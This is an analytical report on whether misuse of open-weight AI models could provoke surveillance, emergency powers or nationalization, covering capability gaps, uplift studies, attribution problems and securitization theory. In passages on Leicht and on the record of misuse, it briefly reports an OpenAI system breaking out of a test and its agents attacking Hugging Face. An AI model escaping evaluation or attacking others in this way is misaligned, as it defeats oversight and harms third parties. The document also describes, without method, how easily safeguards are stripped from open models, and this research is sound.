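# Misuse crises from open-weight AI models and the emergency centralization of control

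## What is the worry?

Some people want developers to release powerful AI models openly, so that no government or company can monopolize them. The backlash argument is that this plan could have the opposite effect. If capable models spread to everyone, a major attack using one becomes more likely, and a government facing a frightened public may respond with mass surveillance, emergency powers or a takeover of the AI industry. Control over AI would then be in fewer hands than before. Someone can accept this argument and still want to prevent a monopoly, since the dispute is over whether openness would prevent one.

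### Open and closed models

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Producing them is expensive, but copying the finished file costs very little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

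A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but never hold the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own or rented machines, and modify them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. With a closed model, he said, a company controls your dealings with the helper, while an open-weight one "you just get to take home".

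People often call these models "open source", but open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, and most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. Below, "open model" means open-weight model, and "diffusion" means the spread of capable models to many independent holders.

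Three properties of open-weight models carry most of the backlash argument.

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but once it has, nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual users, though a determined person could still find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

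Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and companies that serve closed models add filters around them. A person who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and alter it until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Researchers are developing models that resist this tampering, but Bengio and colleagues found it uncertain how well the techniques would withstand real attackers.

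The last property is that the developer does not see how the model is used. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, found accounts using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported them. If those people had run an open model on their own hardware, the developer would have had no account to ban and probably would have found nothing. Tse and colleagues add that developers of open models cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source, which matters when investigators try to learn what an attacker used.

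Closed models are not necessarily safe, and not every open model is dangerous. Someone could steal a closed model's weights and would then have something like an open model, with no safeguards to limit its use, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. The largest open models need so much computing power to run and modify that Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so open models may well soon be able to do what only closed models can do today.

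### Openness as protection against concentrated power

The case for openness starts from the same facts. If nobody can recall a model, nobody can take it away from the people who depend on it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies signed in July, warns that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights, but they regard prohibition as the wrong response.

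Their worry already has an example from June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes the episode as the government's discovery of a kill switch for the technology. The government can't shut off a copy of a model that someone runs on their own machine this way.

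How far does the protection go? Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported that open models only partly address concentrated power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. That seems right as far as it goes. A person with a downloaded model and no data centre is freer than a person with neither, but is hardly a counterweight to a state. It is worth knowing who is talking, too. As the Reuters story in Head Topics' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* explains, open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to closed ones. (OpenAI signed the letter all the same.)

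### The outcomes people fear, and how they differ from regulation

If the backlash argument is right, a backlash would bring both new rules and centralization of control, meaning a shift of authority over AI, or over people through AI, to a national executive or a few bodies under it. Centralization could take three forms.

- Sweeping surveillance: the state watches how people in general use AI, or uses AI to watch people in general, without first having grounds to suspect them.
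- Emergency powers: the executive gains legal powers, or may use existing ones with fewer checks, once it declares or asserts an emergency.
- Nationalization: the state owns the AI developers or, in softer forms, directs what they build, release and secure while leaving them in private hands.

A government could do any one of these without the others. It could direct AI companies closely and leave ordinary users alone, or monitor users without changing who owns the companies.

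Governments regulate dangerous things all the time, and not every safety rule is a step toward tyranny. To tell which measures are, it helps to ask how many people a measure affects, who can check it, and whether it ends. A warrant to read one suspect's messages affects one person, a judge can refuse it, and it expires. An order that every AI company store every conversation for the security services affects nearly everyone. It is more worrying still if it has no end date and is kept secret, which prevents outsiders from checking it.

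Most of what officials and companies proposed in 2026 is well toward the harmless end. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. Such a rule would apply to a small number of developers. It would presumably be permanent, as food safety law is, but permanence becomes alarming when a measure affects many people and few can check it. An even milder proposal, which Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, would have American companies state publicly whether they use Chinese models.

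The June shutdown is harder to place because it does badly on reach and checks but quite well on duration. It cut off users all over the world. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, describes it as a single decision that the administration made in an evening, on verbal evidence and with no approval but its own. It lasted 18 days. The Trump administration's later framework for AI models raises a different problem with checks, because courts, legislators and voters will struggle to restrain a rule they cannot read. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

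### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the backlash argument is a chain of five claims.

1. An attack occurs. Someone uses AI in an attack serious enough to dominate national politics. Perhaps nobody capable of it tries, or defenders stop it, or the AI adds too little to make the difference.
2. Officials and the public blame an open model. They may be mistaken and the argument still goes through, since blame does the political work. But the attacker may have used a closed model or several models at once, and investigators may never find out.
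3. Legislators, courts and the public accept extraordinary measures. Leaders can claim that survival is at stake and still fail to persuade. Scholars of securitization, the process by which an issue comes to count as that kind of threat, study exactly this.
4. The measures centralize control. A government could instead spend its effort on better cyber defences or vaccine stockpiles, or give the new authority to courts and independent testers.
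5. The powers last. Here the chain breaks if the law expires on schedule, a court strikes it down, or a later legislature repeals it.

Open models make an attack easier because users can remove the safeguards. Their use is unseen, so blame is harder to settle, which could help or hurt the argument. Nobody can recall the copies, so a government has no simple remedy after an attack and may then seek control over users and their machines.

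Even if each step in a sequence like this is likely, the whole sequence may not be. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. That would still be far too high, given what is at stake. A partial version could also do harm, even if the powers lasted only five years.

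The argument also requires that diffusion leave control more centralized, on balance, than keeping models closed would. Closed models could lead to a crackdown too, and a world with only closed models starts out more concentrated. Whether diffusion has this effect is the main question about the argument, and the five steps alone don't settle it.

### Who predicts this?

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives a recent version of the central prediction in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026). He argues that AI developers have focused on the risk from weapons of mass destruction and neglected the guns and explosives with which terrorists already kill thousands of people a year. He adds that many plots fail through incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI can help terrorists overcome both. AI already polls badly with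 Americans, and he thinks a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would raise the odds of "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations". These could include direct regulation of safety filters, mandated data collection and surveillance, export controls, and restrictions on the distribution of models.

Two of the four, surveillance and limits on distribution, are close to what the backlash argument predicts. But Brobst covers only the middle of the chain. He does not mention open-weight models, emergency powers or nationalization, or ask whether the new rules would last. The developers he addresses are OpenAI and Anthropic, and when he names the system an attacker consulted, it is ChatGPT, a closed product. The harm he fears from overregulation is that America falls behind China. He also gives no probability for his prediction and no earlier case in which an attack had this effect.

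*Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on American AI policy, describes how restrictions accumulate. Officials react to a scare with a sweeping restriction, critics get part of it reversed, and the next round starts from what remains. Leicht expects this to continue "one crisis at a time", with nationalization among the default impulses at each step. He thinks lockdown could prove unusually stable for AI because a government can use advanced AI to police everyone else's access to it. He also expects open models to be restricted first, since security officials can easily object that anyone can train the guardrails out of them.

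Leicht's own examples, however, mostly involve closed models: the June export controls, and an OpenAI system that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. If incidents at closed developers already lead to tighter control, open models are not necessary for that outcome. The backlash argument therefore depends on open models making matters worse, and Leicht does not try to provide evidence that they do.

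A more modest version of the worry appears in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which warns that a single misuse "could end openness altogether". This predicts only that the protection openness provides would disappear, and leaves open whether surveillance or nationalization would replace it. A government could end open release through fairly ordinary legislation.

Openness can also shrink without a catastrophe. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, Ding and Anderson reported the following month in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released the latest version of its flagship model without the weights. Meanwhile, a White House official told Reuters in late November that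 the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models.

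## Could an open-weight model be behind a major attack, and could anyone prove it?

Open-weight models can probably already help with some serious attacks, especially on computer systems. But as of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly attributed a major attack to one. If such an attack happened, investigators might struggle to show that it had depended on an open model, and politicians might act without waiting for that evidence.

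### How far behind are open models?

The most capable models are still closed, but the best open models are only a few months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

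Open-weight models have been catching up with closed models at hacking. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyberattack tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Security teams need this time to find and repair software flaws with closed models before anyone can download an equivalent. AISI warned that they now have less of it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

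These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers can't easily train a model to pass. It found that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight.

Developers' own claims need checking too. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K3, says that K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested K3 on offensive hacking. One test measured how far a model got toward exploiting 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports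 that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models. K3 also did not refuse to help develop exploits.

CAISI thought GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model at its release, and rated it about level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit, also evaluated it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the results put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind them on safety.

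The strength of an open model's safeguards may matter little to a determined attacker, who can remove them, and more for someone who would give up after a refusal. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper put the cost of removing safeguards by retraining a model at a few thousand dollars at most. He also counted about 15,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had already removed, so many people would not need to do the retraining themselves.

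Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has tested how readily models help with terrorism. Only 2 of 134 models passed completely and 81 failed, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. Closed models did better on average but also had failures. One of Meta's small open models scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and 3 after someone removed its safeguards. Versions without safeguards now appear online within three days of a new model's release on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024.

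A test like this measures only the quality of the text. It is much harder to study whether a person could turn that text into a working attack.

### Would a model make the difference?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model adds to what an attacker could have done without it. The most direct evidence on uplift in biology is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in producing a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

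With about 76 people in each group, that is roughly four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. A trial with so few successes can't rule out a modest benefit, though the result makes it unlikely that the models of the time turned beginners into competent virologists.

Those models dated from mid-2025, which is a serious limitation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models outperforming PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment had failed. If CAISI is right about GLM-5.2, by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model more capable overall than whatever the volunteers had used. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who may get more out of the same advice. Still, it is a useful warning that a model can beat experts on written tests and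 be of little help to a beginner in the lab.

Most terrorists use simple methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Terrorist groups are short of money and skilled people, and a failed experiment can expose them to the police. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. CSIS therefore expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but doesn't expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

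If CSIS is right, a model is most likely to contribute to the kinds of attack that people already carry out without one, which would make the model's contribution very hard to isolate.

Hacking is different because the model can do much of the work itself. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that closed models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far better than people at persistent cyberattacks, and that attackers might not need anything much more powerful to hit important infrastructure on a large scale. He expected an open model with the same abilities around Christmas 2026, assuming open models stay about six months behind. Kimi K3's results give some reason to think that date is too early, though perhaps not by much.

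### Why does the record point to closed models?

The British defence think tank RUSI looked at criminal use of AI in September 2026 and reported in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that most of the documented activity so far had involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models because these are more capable and need no setup, or they may use both kinds and be noticed only by the developers of closed models.

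RUSI's own examples give some support to the idea that detection explains the pattern. Anthropic reported in June that people were increasingly using its models to write malware and steal credentials. In July, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. In each case the company that wrote the report also ran the model. The biological misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September came to light partly for the same reason, as CBS News points out. (Anthropic said only that the activity could support weapons development, not that anyone had built a weapon.)

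The distortion could be large. Suppose that 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones. If companies catch 10 percent of the first group and police come across 1 percent of the second, the public record will contain 100 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones. About 91 percent of documented misuse would involve closed models, even though criminals used both kinds equally. These detection rates are invented, but the real ones could easily differ by as much.

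Evidence that doesn't come from companies is therefore especially valuable, and some of it also points to closed models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), republished by Homeland Security News Wire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. They described using major frontier systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, plan tactics and avoid detection. The best-known frontier systems in those years were mostly closed. In India, investigators filed a charge sheet in May 2026 over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. According to CSIS, it reportedly names ChatGPT and YouTube as sources the main accused used to learn about explosives.

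Not all offenders make this choice. Casper (2025) explained in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people who create sexual abuse images of children favour open models because they can run them offline and nobody moderates the results. So offenders will put up with a less convenient tool when privacy matters enough to them. If closed developers get better at catching terrorists, more terrorists will presumably switch to open models too. The record probably reflects both what attackers have preferred and what companies can see, and is a poor guide to what attackers will use next.

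None of these cases amounts to the attack that the backlash argument requires. Juelich wrote in December 2026 that the known cases had not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks. ENTER.CO reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, and associates them with more than 70 deaths. But such a death may well have occurred even without the AI's help. The most alarming cyber incident of the year, the July attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's own agents. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for the government to scrutinise open models, but acknowledges that some of the most disturbing examples have come from agents using closed ones.

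### A forecast of the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an attack would probably look like. Harvard's Belfer Center published the paper, which Juelich co-wrote, in October. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backward to the decisions that allowed it. The paper reviews how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also sketches two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

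Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the team defines a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could therefore qualify without killing anyone. The team chose these thresholds because some AI laws use similar ones.

Casper predicts that the attacker will probably have used either an open model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He reasons that closed developers can combine refusal training and filters with monitoring for users who keep asking about dangerous subjects, and that together these can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. Developers who have published a model's weights can't use much of this protection.

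An attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would count against the prediction, but this test works only if someone decides before the attack which closed models are well protected. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. If these four count as poorly safeguarded, the prediction covers nearly every model an attacker is likely to use, and hardly anything could refute it.

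The prediction also only partly supports the backlash argument, because it covers both open models and badly protected closed ones, with no estimate of which is likelier to be involved. If a careless company's closed chatbot helped cause the first disaster, the public might turn against AI companies rather than openness. If nobody could identify the model, the prediction would remain untested while the political response went ahead.

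### What would count as proof?

Suppose police arrest a man after an attack and find an open-weight model on his laptop. This shows only that he had the model. It would take further evidence to show that he used it to prepare the attack, and more still to show that the attack would have failed without it. But if an official announces that the attacker had a powerful AI system, many people could conclude that AI caused the attack.

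The easiest fact to establish is that the attacker had the model. Investigators can compare the digital fingerprint of a file on the attacker's laptop with those of published copies, since identical files have identical fingerprints. They may also find a record of the download or a receipt for rented computing power. If someone has altered the model, its fingerprint changes, and investigators have to search for a match among thousands of altered versions. An attacker who ran the model on a rented server or wiped his disk may leave no file to compare.

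To prove that a suspect used a closed model, investigators can ask the company for its logs, which may contain dated requests from the suspect's account. With an open model, the only such logs may be under the attacker's control. Police then depend on saved conversations, traces left by the program that ran the model, drafts and code on the machine, and whatever the suspect or his accomplices tell them. The attacker may have saved nothing. Code can sometimes suggest that an AI system helped to write it. RUSI cites a May 2026 report in which Google expressed high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit. But such a judgement may not identify the model or establish whether it was open.

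Even complete logs can't show whether the attack would have failed without the model. The Delhi charge sheet mentions YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and a man who watches videos about explosives might have managed without the chatbot. Investigators would need to know what the suspect could already do, whether he had tried before and failed, whether the model's advice was correct, whether he followed it, and whether he could have found the same thing in a book. They could also run a small version of Hong and colleagues' trial, giving the model to some people with a similar background and withholding it from others. This would show how much the model helps such people on average, but not whether this man needed it.

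Finding an open model on an attacker's laptop does little by itself to prove that the model was used in the attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose the police seize the laptops of 1,000 attackers, 100 of whom used a certain open model to prepare their attacks and still have it. If one in five of the other 900 has the same model for ordinary reasons, such as homework or programming, that adds 180 laptops. The police will find the model on 280 laptops, but only 100 of their owners, or 36 percent, used it to prepare an attack.

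Suppose also that 20 of the 100 attackers who used the model would have failed without it. Then the model was decisive in 20 of the 280 cases where it was found on a laptop, or about 7 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many people have the model. If only one in a hundred of the other 900 had it, the police would find it on 109 laptops, and the attacker would have used it in 92 percent of these cases. If half of them had it, the figure would fall to 18 percent. Finding the model on a suspect's machine therefore proves less as the model spreads, so the plan of giving everyone a copy weakens this kind of evidence as it succeeds.

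The difficulty of attribution both weakens and strengthens the backlash argument. An honest investigator will find it hard to show that an open model was responsible for an attack, so a government that waited for proof might never get it. But it is just as hard to clear the model. OpenAI could search its records and announce that a suspect had no account, but the developer of an open model has no comparable records.

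### Blame before proof: the anthrax letters

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows that people can assign blame long before anyone has proof. A week after 9/11, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American news organizations, and later to two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney publicly raised a possible link to al-Qaeda. ABC News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the powder contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. The White House disputed this, and laboratory tests did not support it.

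Suspicion later moved to American laboratories. In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft called Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, a "person of interest". Prosecutors never charged him, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, another scientist from the same laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone. A year later, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence could not, by itself, establish where the spores had come from.

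Part of the case against Ivins rested on a flask of spores in his keeping. Genetic tests suggested that the spores in the letters derived from it, but many other people had had access to the flask. The model on the laptop presents much the same problem. A widely downloaded model also narrows the list of suspects far less than the spores did in 2001, since they were a physical substance that only a limited number of laboratories had.

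The government did not wait to learn who had sent the letters before acting. In 2002, six years before officials publicly named Ivins, Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous pathogens. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that he might give to al-Qaeda, as Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts. The letters were far from the only reason for that belief, but they had made the danger feel real. The same article warns that although terrorists in the years after 9/11 produced only crude weapons of mass destruction, AI and synthetic biology may let their successors make better ones.

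Officials can be reasonable in acting before there is proof. Another attack may follow the first, and it would be foolish to wait for a trial to end before securing a power station. Problems arise when a provisional suspicion becomes the public explanation and measures based on it stay in place after the evidence has changed.

Ordinary people can blame someone for an attack before officials do. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online falsely identified a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the claim spread to traditional media. CSIS expects AI-generated images and recordings to add to this kind of confusion, and expects extremists to use them to claim attacks they did not commit. A group could just as easily lie about which tools it used. It might name a famous open model to frighten people or provoke a crackdown, and nobody would have the records to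 contradict it.

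## How does an attack come to justify extraordinary measures?

Even an attack that frightens a country will change its laws only if someone with influence presents it as part of a threat that ordinary politics can't handle, and the people whose cooperation matters accept that claim. Securitization theory, which describes this process, is more useful for explaining how a past government won support for extraordinary measures than for predicting whether the next one will.

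### The claim that survival is at stake

Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, set out the idea in a 1995 essay, "Securitization and Desecuritization". He treated talk of security as a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action, as making a promise does. An official who calls a problem a matter of national security claims the right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School.

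Suppose attackers use a modified open model to disable hospital computers in several cities. Sixty patients die, police find the model on a suspect's laptop, and the president speaks on television that night. In the theory's terms, the president is the securitizing actor, and the referent object is whatever the president says must survive. That might be the hospitals or the whole nation. The choice matters because a threat to hospitals suggests spending on hospital security, while a threat to the nation can justify almost anything.

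The president also has to say what the existential threat is. The police can deal with the threat if it is the attackers, but defining it as every model that anyone can download implicates millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

So far the president has only made a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized when the audience accepts the claim, and here the audience might include legislators, judges, technology companies and voters. For Buzan and his co-authors, the claim had to win enough acceptance for leaders to justify breaking the normal rules, even if the government never adopted emergency measures. A popular law to pay for better hospital security would not count, since it breaks none of those rules.

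Such a claim is more likely to succeed if it follows a familiar plot, with a mortal danger, a point after which it will be too late, and a way out. The speaker needs authority, and it helps if people already find the thing in question threatening. A president who could point to sixty deaths would meet most of these conditions. The weak part is the way out. Nobody can recall copies of the model already in circulation, so critics could reply that it is too late for a ban to work.

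Some subjects are so widely accepted as urgent that no one has to argue the point again. Buzan and his co-authors observed that in the Netherlands, mentioning dikes is enough to convey urgency. If AI acquired that status, officials could skip much of the work of persuading people that extraordinary measures are needed.

### Who has to agree?

The early theory was vague about the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005) that a security claim, unlike a wedding vow, needs more than the right person saying the right words. The speaker has to persuade particular people, and success depends on circumstances outside the speech, including whether the danger is plain to see. Balzacq also distinguished moral support, such as public sympathy, from formal support, such as a vote in parliament.

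Paul Roe used this distinction in 2008 to study Britain's decision to invade Iraq. In March 2003 the House of Commons backed the government by 412 votes to 149, a month after hundreds of thousands of people had marched against the war in London. The government had the formal support it needed even though much of the public disagreed.

A government that already has the legal power may not need anyone's formal support. No legislature voted on the June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Next Web, the order was the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic called it disproportionate and warned that the precedent could stop every frontier developer from releasing new models, but it switched the two models off. This episode doesn't fit well with an account of securitization that requires an audience to be persuaded first.

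### Controls that arrive without a speech

Didier Bigo, a founder of the Paris School, thinks the Copenhagen scholars pay too much attention to dramatic speeches. In his 2002 article "Security and Immigration", he described how police, border officials, intelligence agencies and private contractors turn migration into a security problem through daily work such as building databases, profiling travellers and checking visas. Nobody has to announce that the nation's survival is at stake for this to happen. Each organization also has a budget and expertise to protect.

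After the hospital attack, cloud companies might check the identity of everyone who rents computing power. Websites might keep records of who downloads which model, and an intelligence agency might add those records to the signs it treats as suspicious. Each step could be legal and even sensible, but together they could amount to sweeping surveillance that someone watching only for a declared state of emergency would miss.

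Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied how official documents turn broad concern about AI into procedures. They collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They recorded which terms appeared together in any 15-word stretch of text. They then built a network of terms for each jurisdiction, looked for the best-connected terms, and ranked the terms most closely associated with "safety". On their scale, 0 means two terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they never appear apart.

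In the EU texts, "high risk" had the most connections, and "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). They take this to mean that the United States treats AI as an engineering system whose risks each sector manages. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), and the best-connected terms in the Chinese texts concerned generated content and its labelling. They therefore see China as governing AI to keep society politically stable.

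If Guo and Zhang are right, the same attack could lead to stricter certification in Europe and tighter registration and content rules in China. But their American result is fragile. In their published counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, and a single use of a word would produce that count if the window advances one word at a time. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows.

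The study also assumes, without testing, that governments have already securitized AI. The EU passed its AI Act through the ordinary legislative process, which Buzan and his co-authors would count as normal politics. Certificates, audits and filings are closer to what Bigo describes, though policy texts alone can't show how officials use them.

### When would it be justified?

Wæver generally preferred to move issues out of the language of security and back into normal politics. Rita Floyd disagrees that this is always better. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), she adapts just war theory to ask when securitization is morally permissible. She argues that there must be a real existential threat to something that deserves protection, and that the people responding must sincerely intend to protect it. They must expect the response to do more good than harm and have a better chance of success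 than the alternatives. They must limit the damage and respect certain human rights during the response, and end it once the threat has passed.

If investigators found that the hospital attackers could strike again within days using the same model, a temporary order telling websites to stop hosting it might pass Floyd's test. Permanent monitoring of everyone's AI conversations would almost certainly fail, because it would harm far more people than necessary and would have no end. For measures between these two, the answer depends largely on how real the threat is, which the original theory deliberately leaves aside.

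To say that officials have securitized something is therefore not to say that they invented the danger. Governments that treated a Nazi invasion as a threat to their survival were correct. Political attention can still be badly out of proportion to harm. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared about 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries with an average of 5,312 terrorism deaths a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. The second figure is about 3.5 percent of the first, yet governments treat terrorism as the emergency. (Past deaths are a poor guide to a possible engineered pandemic, however, so the comparison doesn't settle how much attention AI-enabled terrorism deserves.)

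The theory is also little help in forecasting a crackdown. It lists conditions that make acceptance more likely, but not how much each one matters or how many are enough. If the hospital appeal failed, a scholar could always find a missing condition. Researchers also often infer from extraordinary measures that an audience accepted a claim, then use that acceptance to explain the measures.

### Why old proposals return after a disaster

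*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, gives a more concrete account of when issues reach the top of the agenda. It calls some disasters "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, harm an identifiable place or group, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted a change an opportunity to push for it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

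Misuse of an open model doesn't automatically have this effect. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. No emergency followed in the United States. Scattered intrusions that the public hears about in a company's report have little in common with an oil spill on the evening news, whereas the hospital attack would be much more like one.

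John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain which measures governments turn to after such an event. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, but occasionally they line up and a "policy window" opens. The window may soon close, so an advocate with a finished proposal has a great advantage over someone who starts drafting after the disaster. The proposal may have been written for a different problem, as parts of the Patriot Act were.

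Advocates of restrictions on open models already have proposals to build on. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) relays a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The China FIREWALL Act, a congressional proposal, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software that relies on them. A Senate defence bill would impose similar limits on the Pentagon. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the Senate text also covers "derivative models", so a company could not escape the rule by lightly modifying a banned model and renaming it.

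Both bills deal with what the government itself uses. After an attack, though, extending their definitions to private companies would be quicker than writing a new law. Kingdon's account gives no reason to expect the quickest measure to fit the attack. If the hospital attackers had used an American open model, a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them.

### Why powers may fail to shrink back

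In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs found a ratchet effect in American government during the two world wars and the Great Depression. The government's authority expanded in each crisis and contracted afterwards, but did not return to the path it would otherwise have followed.

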